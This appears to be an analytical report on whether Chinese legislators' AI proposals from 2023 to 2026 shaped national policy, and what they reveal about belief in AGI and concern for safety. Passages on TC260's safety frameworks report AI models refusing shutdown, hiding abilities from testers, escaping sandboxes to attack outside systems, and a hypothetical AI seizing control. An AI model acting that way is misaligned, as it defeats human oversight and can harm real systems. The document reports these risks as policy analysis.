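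In August 2025 the State Council issued its full document on AI+. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, says AI+ aims to spread AI throughout society and combine it closely with existing activities. AI+ is the closest China has come to a new national AI plan since 2017, so it partly meets Liu's call for a plan, but it is about using AI.

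In March 2026, the government included "exploring pathways towards AGI development" in the 15th Five-Year Plan. AI Safety in China considers this the first mention of AGI in a major national policy document since the brief one in 2023. It calls the wording cautious because "exploring pathways" implies neither an early date for AGI nor confidence in one method.

The phrase falls far short of the nuclear-scale priority and research clusters Zhu asked for. It is an instruction to explore pathways and does not give any ministry a budget, a deadline or a laboratory to build.

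The Plan is closer to Zhu's scientific views. Zhu has said there is more than one path to AGI, and the Plan also promotes robots, AI agents and "swarm intelligence", in which many machines work together. But many Chinese researchers doubt that larger language models will be enough to reach AGI, and an official who did not know how to build AGI might have chosen the same words.

The official language closest to the organisation Zhu wanted is in the April 2025 study session. According to the Chinese readout, Xi called for making full use of the "new whole-nation system", the Party's modern term for concentrating the country's resources on a technology, as the nuclear programme did. He also wanted companies to lead joint research with universities and users, much as Liu had proposed in 2023. However, Party leaders had applied the whole-nation phrase to chips and other technologies before Zhu's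 proposal, and in the readout it refers to AI in general.

Liu's 2024 request was more practical and called for five years of research support and special projects on computing power, data and algorithms. The title of one chapter in the Plan's Chinese text refers to the efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. This is weak evidence that the request influenced the Plan, because engineers everywhere divide the subject into those three parts. China does not appear to have adopted a separate AGI development plan.

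### Computing power, chips and open source

State support for computing and chips began years before these proposals. The government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and launched the East Data, West Computing programme in February 2022. Proposals in 2023 for domestic chips or better use of data centres were therefore requests to expand existing policy.

Kou Gang's March 2023 proposal for a shared network of computing centres is close in design to the "supercomputing internet" that the science ministry began work on the next month. The project was meant to link the country's supercomputing centres and sell their services through one platform, which opened a year later. A ministry would struggle to plan such a project in a month, so officials were probably preparing it before they received Kou's proposal. He may have heard about it, or seen the same problem at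 a university that had to use the centres.

In March 2025 Liu asked for financial support for Chinese AI chips and for state-owned enterprises to favour models developed on them. Seven weeks later, at the study session, Xi called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, so that China would control its own AI hardware and software. He promised support through taxes, finance and government procurement. Liu had complained about missing software as well as chips, so Xi's priorities overlapped a good deal with Liu's.

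Most of that overlap concerns long-standing policy. Liu's unusual idea was to make procurement depend on the chips used to train a model, but the readout mentions procurement only as one of several kinds of support. At most, Liu may have given officials a recent example of a problem they already meant to solve.

Zhang Yunquan and Kou differed on whether to concentrate computing power in a few places or connect what already existed. The government promised both in its 2026 work report, so either of them could claim to have persuaded it. Xinhua's *China's AI push shaping a burgeoning 'smart economy'* (2026) lists "hyper-scale" computing clusters, which would suit Zhang, and better national coordination of computing power, which would suit Kou. The premier also wanted computing and electricity planned together, because many inland regions have plenty of renewable energy while demand is growing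 in the big economic centres.

Zhang also made a more distinctive request, for a single sovereign model, which the government has not followed. The Plan calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to develop in parallel. In March 2026, Zhou asked for guidance on where to build inference clusters, but this was too late to affect either the work report or the Plan.

Zhou has a better claim to have influenced policy on open source, because he proposed several national open-source projects in 2023. In October 2026 the State Council's General Office published an opinion on AI and employment in which it promised to build high-quality open-source AI communities and carry out a group of good open-source projects. The wording is similar to Zhou's, but the opinion came three and a half years later, and officials had plenty of other reasons to support open source. The previous Five-Year Plan,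 adopted in 2021, had already backed open-source communities, and DeepSeek had since shown how much a company could gain from releasing its models.

### Labels on AI-made content

At the March 2025 session, Li Dongsheng called for platforms to make users label deepfakes. On 14 March, three days after the NPC session closed, China's internet regulator and three other bodies published rules on labelling AI-made text, images, audio and video. The rules took effect that September.

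Regulators had already published a draft for comment in September 2024, so those dates alone don't show that Li's proposal led to the rules. In the same month, the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which called for rules on labelling AI output, with requirements for "explicit and implicit labels". A viewer can see or hear an explicit label, while an implicit one is hidden in the file for software to read. Rules in force since January 2023 already required labels on some deepfakes.

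Li therefore asked for something the regulator was about to publish. He may not have known the final text was ready, or he may have wanted to support it publicly. Lei Jun's request that year for tighter control of imitated faces and voices has the same timing problem with respect to labels.

### Standards and emergency plans

Zhou's 2024 request for national standards came six months before TC260's first framework. The framework is guidance, not law, but it covers some of the dangers he had named, including false output, attacks on models, and the use of AI to write malicious code. It also describes a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. TC260 recommended grading AI systems by risk, registering those above a certain level of computing or reasoning ability, and having emergency controls for AI in government and critical infrastructure.

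The framework matches Zhou's proposal only in general terms. TC260 separated flaws in the technology from risks in its use, rather than adopting Zhou's three kinds of security. The committee said it wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in October 2023, five months before Zhou's proposal. Zhou was also not alone in calling for human control. During the 2024 session the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that "brakes should be checked before setting off" and listed human control among the things that AI safety requires.

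In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee asked only for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. In April 2025 Xi went further and called for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China described this as one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level document up to then. Neither Zhou nor Qi Xiangdong had made emergency response a main request before Xi spoke.

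Xi's words reappear almost unchanged in the Five-Year Plan, where the government calls for managing risks over the whole life of an AI system through safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Plan's only examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The 2026 work report was also the first to include a promise to improve AI governance.

Miao Wei argued for an emergency system at the same session, nearly a year after Xi and too late for the Plan. His proposal for regular drills across departments was more concrete. An official from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies has since mentioned emergency testing of AI systems, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), whereas Miao wanted government departments to practise working together.

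### The 2026 safety framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, has a section on regulatory sandboxes, which Miao had requested six months earlier. The committee wants the sandboxes to be flexible, dynamic and controllable, and to give new products room for errors and correction.

Miao's request came in time for the drafters to use it, but sandboxes were already a familiar tool. China's central bank had been running one for financial technology since about 2020, and European lawmakers had included them in the EU's AI Act. The drafters could have learned of the idea without Miao, though as a former industry minister he may have strengthened the case for it.

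This language also somewhat resembles the safe harbour Zhou proposed in 2025. TC260 agrees with him that a statistical model can't be absolutely reliable. But it still puts hallucination first in its list of model risks, and it links the room for error to sandboxes and other controlled trials, whereas Zhou wanted leniency for products already on the market.

The new framework has much more on AI agents and cyberattacks than the first version. TC260 warns that an attacker can now tell an AI in ordinary language to carry out a complex attack. Defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may fail against this. Zhou and Qi told reporters something similar in March 2026.

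The framework also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. TC260 attributes these accounts to industry reports. Some of the cases had happened only that summer. In July, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an American site for sharing AI models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that bypass sandboxes and attack outside systems. The July incident gave the drafters reason to write about agents even without Qi's warning.

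Chinese officials were already concerned about AI escaping human control when Qi warned about it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about this risk in the framework's second version, published in September 2025. Qi's warning came six months after that version and eighteen months after the first.

Qi's call for "safety guardrails" did come before a May 2026 policy in which three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper actions, and wanted users to keep the final decision. Officials have also begun drafting a compulsory national standard on agent safety. These measures are far more detailed than Qi's reported remarks. Many Chinese users had just given agents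 control of their computers, so regulators could see the problem for themselves.

Security companies may influence such documents more directly. Companies helped draft both recent versions, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A company in the drafting group can suggest wording and explain it to the people who decide. If 360 or Qi-Anxin took part, Zhou's or Qi's ideas could have reached the text that way, whatever happened to their CPPCC proposals.

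The security companies' strongest claim to have influenced national policy rests on a clause in the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity. Both men had asked for this earlier, but Qi had also wanted a special fund, which the clause does not provide. Using AI to detect attacks was already ordinary practice in the industry, so legislators could have heard of it from almost any specialist.

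### Ma Yide and the effect of AI on jobs

In March 2026 Ma Yide, an NPC deputy and dean of an intellectual property law school in Beijing, proposed that the state assess AI's effect on employment. Later that year the State Council's General Office told officials to do so. The government had already made related announcements before Ma spoke, so the instruction is weak evidence that he influenced policy.

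China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* (2026) describes Ma's proposal in detail. He was worried about office workers such as translators and customer service staff, and about graduates, because companies were hiring fewer beginners. A senior expert could use an AI instead of a junior assistant. Workers in their thirties and forties might see their skills lose value long before they could retire. People who lose a job often move into services, but Ma thought AI shopping guides, delivery robots and self-driving cars could replace service workers too.

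Ma modelled his proposal on environmental impact assessment. A company planning to replace many workers with AI would assess the effects beforehand and monitor them afterwards. If a project destroyed more jobs than it created, the company would have to pay for retraining and help with finding new work. Ma also wanted unemployment insurance to recognise job losses caused by technology, with longer benefits and living subsidies during training. Companies that gained from AI might help pay for this through higher social insurance contributions or a special fund.

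The comparison with pollution is imperfect. An inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, but it is much harder to tell whether a company has 200 fewer employees than two years ago because AI replaced them or because sales fell. A company could also avoid the assessment by leaving vacancies unfilled, which would hurt the same graduates Ma was worried about.

The official work had started earlier. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee called for better assessment of how new technology affects employment. On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry announced that it would issue a document on AI and jobs, United Daily News reported, citing Xinhua. The government had its own reasons to act, as unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who were not students was 16.5 percent in December. In the March 2026 work report, the government also promised to help employment adapt to AI.

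In July, after the session, the labour ministry and three other bodies called for faster work on a system to assess AI's effect on jobs, according to etnet. Under the General Office's opinion, published on 23 October, officials who review AI projects in fields that require market-access approval must also assess the risk to jobs if a project could cause a large shock. For projects in other fields, they are to assess this risk as circumstances warrant.

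The opinion also tells officials to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to be careful about its pace in labour-intensive industries. It encourages companies to try a "buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers early and help them move to other jobs.

An assessment during project review is fairly close to Ma's environmental model, so he might have influenced the details. But the general idea was already official policy five months before his proposal. The opinion is also less strict with companies than Ma's proposal, since it only encourages them to try the buffer period. In Xinhua's summary of the opinion's 18 tasks, one task is to create an income-distribution system suited to AI, which might eventually cover Ma's idea that companies gaining from AI should share the costs. The summary mentions no special fund and no separate category of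 technological unemployment.

Ma may well have known about the ministry's plans from the briefings that agencies give deputies before the session. If so, his proposal gave the ministry public support and perhaps useful detail.

Liu has a stronger claim than Ma to have influenced policy on jobs. He proposed AI-unemployment insurance, early warning and free training more than half a year before the Central Committee called for better assessment. The 2026 opinion includes monitoring, early warning and training, though Xinhua's summary lists no dedicated insurance. Early warning and training are also standard parts of Chinese employment policy. Even so, Liu's claim on jobs is somewhat stronger than his claim on AGI.

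### Verdicts case by case

The table shows how the main cases fare on the first three tests. It has no column for official credit because that is not established for any of them. "Possible" means the dates allow influence and the requests overlap with the policy, but the policy has other good explanations.

| Request | Closest policy | Did the request come first? | Specific match? | Earlier official source or other explanation | Verdict |
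|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu 2023: national AGI programme | Politburo sentence (April 2023); phrase in the Five-Year Plan (2026) | Yes | Weak | ChatGPT | Programme not adopted; influence on the wording unproven |
| Liu 2024: AGI development plan | AI+ (2024 and 2025); Five-Year Plan | Too late for the launch of AI+ | Weak | 2017 AI plan; AI+ itself | Separate plan apparently not adopted |
| Kou 2023: connected computing centres | Supercomputing internet (April 2023) | By about a month | Strong | Preparation probably under way | Unlikely |
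| Liu 2025: support for domestic chips | Politburo study session (April 2025) | Yes | Partial | Chip fund since 2014 | Added support to existing policy at most |
| Zhou 2023: national open-source projects | Opinion on AI and jobs (October 2026) | Yes | Partial | Previous Five-Year Plan; DeepSeek | Possible, but weak |
| Li Dongsheng 2025: deepfake labels | Labelling rules (March 2025) | No | Strong | Draft rules of September 2024 | No |
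| Zhou 2024: standards for large models | Safety framework 1.0 (September 2024) | Yes | Weak | Xi's initiative of October 2023 | Unlikely |
| Zhou and Qi: AI for cyber defence | Cybersecurity Law amendment (October 2025) | Yes | Partial | Common industry practice | Possible |
| Miao 2026: emergency system | Five-Year Plan (March 2026) | No | Strong, except for drills | Xi's speech of April 2025 | No |
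| Miao 2026: regulatory sandbox | Safety framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Yes | Partial | Central bank's sandbox | Possible |
| Qi 2026: guardrails for powerful AI | Policy on agents (May 2026); safety framework 3.0 | Yes | Weak | Earlier frameworks; incidents with agents | Unlikely |
| Liu 2025: protection against job losses | Opinion on AI and jobs (October 2026) | Yes | Partial | Existing employment policy | Possible |
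| Ma 2026: assessment of effects on jobs | Opinion on AI and jobs (October 2026) | Before the opinion, but after the ministry's announcement | Strong on assessment, weak on funding | Central Committee's call of October 2025 | No for the idea; possible for details |

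## What the proposals show about belief in AGI and concern for safety

Outsiders have used the AI proposals to draw conclusions about three groups: the proposers, China's technical elite (the scientists, engineers and founders who would have to build AGI), and Xi Jinping and his colleagues. A proposal can be good evidence of its author's views but almost no evidence of Xi's.

"Belief in AGI" also needs a definition. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", uses the slang term "AGI-pilled" for people who think AI will probably surpass humans at nearly all mental work within years rather than decades. Someone can think AGI is possible, and want the state to fund it, without being AGI-pilled.

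### From a proposal to its author

A proposal is decent evidence of what its author believes if the author says the same thing when not asking for anything, or could lose something by making it. Zhu Songchun has been consistent. He was arguing for his own route to AGI in 2017, and Yuan reported that he told a Peking University forum in January 2025 that China needed "independence of thought" in science. He very probably believes that his kind of AGI is achievable, but it is much less clear whether he expects it within a few years.

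Liu Qingfeng's views are harder to interpret. In 2024 he called AGI a "must-win" for China in its rivalry with the United States, according to Yu. But he measured progress by comparing Chinese models with GPT-4, so his claim could have been about chatbots.

The lack of a proposal on AGI is poor evidence that someone doesn't believe in it. In February 2025, for example, Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory wrote in People's Daily that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong", the older terms for narrow and human-like AI, but he does not seem to have publicised a proposal on strong AI at any of the four sessions.

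### From the proposers to the technical elite

To infer Chinese AI researchers' views from their proposals, an outsider would need to know how many researchers hold seats, everything those researchers filed, and whether they resemble researchers without seats. An anonymous survey would be far more useful.

The timing of selection makes the proposals a less reliable guide to belief in AGI. The state filled the seats around the start of 2023, just before the boom in large models. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI later that year. Both speak openly about AGI, but neither is among the publicised proposers. In *Does China care about AGI?*, an article in his newsletter High Capacity, Chan (2026) quotes Liang calling AGI his company's "destination" and reports that Yang named his company after a "moonshot" to reach it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, goes further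 and expects AI to pass human level and then improve itself.

Other prominent people disagree. The ChinaTalk debate cites Robin Li, the head of Baidu, who says today's best AI is far from AGI. It also cites Allen Zhu Xiaohu, an investor who dismissed AGI's advocates as "delusional" and then said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe. The proposals don't show how many people hold each view.

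### From either group to the leadership

Proposals are messages to the leadership, so they are weak evidence of what the leaders think. Xi would have received Zhu's request whether or not he expected AGI. But the Party controls who gets a seat and what the press may print, so the coverage shows that it tolerates public calls for AGI, as it does for many things that it never funds.

Budgets, orders to ministries and speeches would be better evidence than the proposals. The analyst Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that Politburo study sessions let experts inform the leaders and let Xi signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. But outsiders see only a readout of these sessions, which officials write for publication.

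### What comes between a belief and a published proposal

Several factors affect which beliefs reach a newspaper and in what form, and the first is who has a seat. Zhu's 2023 call for an AGI programme reached the CPPCC because Zhu, the head of an AGI institute, was a member. If a sceptical computer scientist had held the seat instead, there might have been no such call, even with the same range of opinion in Chinese laboratories.

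A proposer's business also affects what he asks for. China Daily reported that in 2026 Zhou Hongyi wanted the state to support companies with both security and AI capabilities in developing "security agents" to fix software flaws and trace attacks. His own company, 360, fits that description. He may be right about the need, but he would have had a business reason to make the request even if he thought AI was no more dangerous than ordinary software.

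Proposers also adopt official slogans. Xi began to speak of "new quality productive forces" in September 2023, and in March 2024 China Daily's account of Liu's plan described AGI as a key part of them. In 2026 the premier's work report called for a "smart economy", and Liu said this phrase had impressed him most, according to an article on the World Internet Conference website (2026). A slogan makes a request easier for officials to accept, so it reveals little about why the proposer made it. Readers can look instead at what he wanted the state to do.

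Company press offices then choose what to send to reporters. Global Times used an iFlytek document to report on Liu's plan and added a separate company statement about iFlytek's products. The article leaves out the measures on law and ethics, so someone who read only that article could conclude that Liu had ignored the risks.

Headlines can make proposals seem more concerned with safety than they are. Shine's *The slippery slope*, an article on the 2025 session, has a headline about technology heads warning of a "disaster zone", but Zhou asked regulators to be more lenient. A count based on headlines could wrongly list his request as a safety proposal.

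Foreign editors and translators also affect how the proposals come across in English. ChinaTalk put Zhu's atomic bomb comparison at the top of its 2023 roundup, and a post on an English-language forum quoted that passage when it linked to the article. Further down the roundup, Lian Yuming, the CPPCC member who heads an urban development institute, told people not to worry about AI replacing them. The Global Times article describes Liu as wanting to narrow the gap with the United States in "AGI general base platforms". "AGI" in that translation must mean existing models, since the United States could hardly lead in something that nobody had built.

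The filters bias the evidence in different directions. Since 2024, Chinese slogans have encouraged proposers to talk about AI applications, while foreign readers are more likely to hear about the exceptions who mention AGI.

### How much a proposal should change an observer's mind

A rough calculation shows why even a dramatic proposal is weak evidence about the leadership. The numbers are illustrative, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

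Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent probability that China's top leaders expect human-level AGI within ten years. At least one publicised call for a national AGI programme is likely whether or not they do, because more than 5,000 people can file proposals and some of them would gain from such a programme. Say the probability of a call is 80 percent if the leaders expect AGI and 60 percent if they don't.

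Dividing 0.8 by 0.6 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.33, which measures how strongly the call favours one hypothesis over the other. The observer multiplies the starting odds by this ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.33 gives 0.33, or a probability of 25 percent. After hearing a scientist compare AGI to the atomic bomb, the observer should raise their estimate by five percentage points.

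Liu's request a year later should change the observer's estimate less than Zhu's did, because both men were responding to ChatGPT and both led organisations that could expect money from the programmes they proposed. If Liu's request has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 given Zhu's, the probability rises only from 25 to about 27 percent.

A line in a Five-Year Plan should be better evidence, because the leadership controls the document. But the 2026 line was only an instruction to explore paths towards AGI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post, notes that this took up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Leaders who expected AGI soon would probably have written more.

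| Evidence | Probability if leaders expect AGI | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A publicised call for an AGI programme | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% |
| Any mention of AGI in a Five-Year Plan | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| Only a brief, cautious mention | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 27% |
| A named programme with money and a deadline | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 60% |

The second row is the sum of the two rows below it. An observer who notices only that the Plan mentions AGI will raise their estimate to 43 percent, but one who also notices how little the Plan says about AGI will raise it only to 27 percent.

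Even 27 percent may be too high, because the drafters of the national plan may have reused a stock phrase. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, quotes a May 2023 policy in which the city of Beijing promises to explore "new paths toward AGI", and the Chinese wording in the national plan is nearly identical. If such reuse raises the probability of a brief mention under sceptical leaders from 0.2 to 0.3, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the phrase provides no evidence either way.

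### Is Beijing racing to build AGI?

Johnson, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, makes the fullest case that it is. He starts with the 2017 national AI plan, which included research on general AI theory. Beijing's city government and two ministries backed the creation of Zhu's institute in 2020. In 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions, and in April 2025 Shanghai announced an AGI programme covering robots, science and brain-inspired systems, among other fields. Johnson sees the State Council's AI+ document of August 2025 as part of the same effort.

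His best argument is that applications and frontier research support each other. Applications bring growth and help the Party justify its rule, while research frees China from dependence on foreign technology. If he is right, a government that emphasizes industrial applications may still be pursuing AGI.

However, Johnson uses the term AGI so broadly that almost any government that encourages companies to use chatbots would count as pursuing it. He cites the industry ministry's June 2025 discussion of general and industry-specific large models as evidence that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. He also describes the AI agents promoted under AI+ as "applied AGI".

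*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a CSET report, argues that China has a broader idea of how to reach AGI than the United States and sees robots and other physical systems as an important route. This fits Zhu's research well, and it means that observers who look only for enormous language models could miss a serious Chinese effort to reach AGI. But China has strong commercial reasons to build robots, so a robotics programme doesn't show that its sponsors expect AGI.

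Chan thinks Beijing puts applications first because Chinese officials are unsure that current methods lead to AGI, don't assume that the first country to reach AGI wins everything, and treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, took a similar view of competition at a conference in early 2026, saying that Chinese teams could quickly copy a technical path once someone had shown that it works.

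The Skeptic in the ChinaTalk debate makes a related argument about budgets. After the Politburo mentioned AGI in 2023, the industry ministry included it in a funding round, but the projects aimed for data centres with only 1,024 AI chips, and the ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan over five years. That was about $28 billion a year, spread across areas from chips to drones, while the American Stargate project intended to spend $100 billion a year. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government.

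Chan and the Skeptic both cite a 2023 People's Daily article as evidence that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. The passage Chan quotes supports that reading less than they suggest, because it calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as able to generalise from experience as people do. The AI it describes falls well short of superintelligence but is more than a chatbot that can handle several tasks.

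Chan also proposes three observable signs of a real race: Beijing would import as many advanced American chips as it could, take control of companies' data centres, and stop companies from giving away their best models. He saw none of these in February 2026. That August, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to close their models, although the government was reportedly considering export limits on the most advanced ones.

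These signs would more reliably reveal a short race to AGI than a long one. Leaders who expected AGI in fifteen years might well limit chip imports now to help Chinese manufacturers develop. Export limits could also have a commercial or military purpose unrelated to AGI.

Most commentary on the 2026 Plan also took the applications-first view. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese models were doing. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* also read the AGI phrase as cautious. Under AI+, the government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. MERICS, a German research institute, describes these targets as aspirations meant to guide where officials and companies direct their efforts.

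People who see the proposals mostly as lobbying make a narrower claim, which few have argued at length. Yu suspected self-interest in one of Zhou's requests. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes a Shanghai "AGI Bar" with jokes about bubbles, and calls AGI a business buzzword in that context. She recommends asking what speakers mean by AGI and whom they mean by "China". Liang, an industry minister and a bar owner can all use the term without having any belief about machines in common.

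Johnson, Chan and the ChinaTalk debate rely on policy documents, speeches and spending, and none cites a Two Sessions proposal. Yu uses the proposals but warns that delegates' words are not the same as government actions. The proposals have played a smaller part in the argument over whether China is racing to build AGI than one might expect from the attention to Zhu's comparison.

### How the requests changed from 2023 to 2026

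The proposals' subjects changed every year, usually after a new product or official phrase appeared. Beijing Review (2026) traces the products from ChatGPT to DeepSeek to the "lobster" agents of 2026. The official phrases come from the premier's work reports, as Xinhua describes them.

| Session | New product people were discussing | Official AI theme | Prominent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT | No AI+ programme yet | Chinese large models, shared computing power, data, an AGI programme |
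| 2024 | Sora, OpenAI's video generator | AI+ | Uses in industry, sovereign AI, security standards, an AGI plan |
| 2025 | DeepSeek's reasoning model | AI+ continued | Domestic chips, leniency on hallucination, deepfake rules, an AI law |
| 2026 | Agents that operate a computer | "Smart economy" | Computing power for agents, cyber defence, jobs, emergency planning |

No prominent call for an AGI programme appeared in 2025 or 2026, even though AGI seemed closer after DeepSeek's success. If the proposals reflected a growing race to AGI, such calls should have become more common. Johnson could answer that the state had by then adopted AGI as a goal, so nobody needed to ask for it. This is possible, but he would then be treating both the calls and their absence as signs of a race.

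The applications-first reading fits the last three sessions much better. Just before the 2026 session, MLex's *China's AI push takes spotlight as Two Sessions nears* (2026) reported that lawmakers' proposals concentrated on data gaps, smart manufacturing and robots, in line with AI+. But the proposals match AI+ partly because official briefings encourage deputies to work on the government's priorities, so the match is better evidence of what the government wanted than of what the proposers believed. The reading fits the 2023 session less well, because AI+ did not yet exist and several proposers wanted to build better base models.

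Lobbying best explains how individual proposers' requests changed. Zhou moved from large models to specialised applications and then to agents, always keeping a role for security companies. Liu asked for domestic chips when iFlytek was one of the few companies training models on them. But self-interest doesn't explain every request. Liu also wanted companies to report the jobs that AI displaced, and Miao Wei, who had no obvious commercial interest, asked for emergency drills.

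The proposals from 2023 to 2026 seem to reflect a mixture of lobbying and official priorities, along with the views of a few people who believed in AGI and said so when ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. They don't show whether Xi expects AGI, because the same proposals could have appeared whether or not China's leaders expected it.

### What follows about concern for safety

The proposals in ChinaTalk's 2023 roundup did not mention AI safety in the sense of keeping control of very capable AI, but some warned of other risks. Qi Xiangdong expected ChatGPT to help people who couldn't code become hackers. Kou Gang, the professor who wanted to connect computing centres, was worried about leaked data and false information, and wanted ethical norms with clear legal limits. A reader commented under the roundup that the lack of any mention of AI safety was "quite worrisome".

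The security proposers' concern about attacks and fraud is easy to believe, but their concern about control is harder to assess. Zhou raised it in 2024 along with more ordinary risks, and proposed to address all these risks by building security into the models and setting state standards for testing them. When Qi raised it in 2026, the industry minister was saying much the same in public.

An outsider who judged the leadership's concern by these proposals would probably have underestimated it. Official safety frameworks have discussed loss of control in more detail than any publicised proposal. In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council called for risk warning and emergency systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. VOA adds that Beijing's idea of AI safety also covers politically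 sensitive content.

In November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, made a stronger statement. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

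The warning is also some evidence of belief in AGI. The Believer in the ChinaTalk debate argues that people who don't believe in truly transformative AI have no reason to fear extinction from it. That goes a little too far, because a careful government may prepare for something it considers unlikely. Still, the Party controls *Qiushi* and does not write CPPCC members' proposals, so the article should count as stronger evidence than Zhu's request. How much stronger depends on whether the leaders approved the argument or it was only the journal's view. The article did not call for AI development to slow down.
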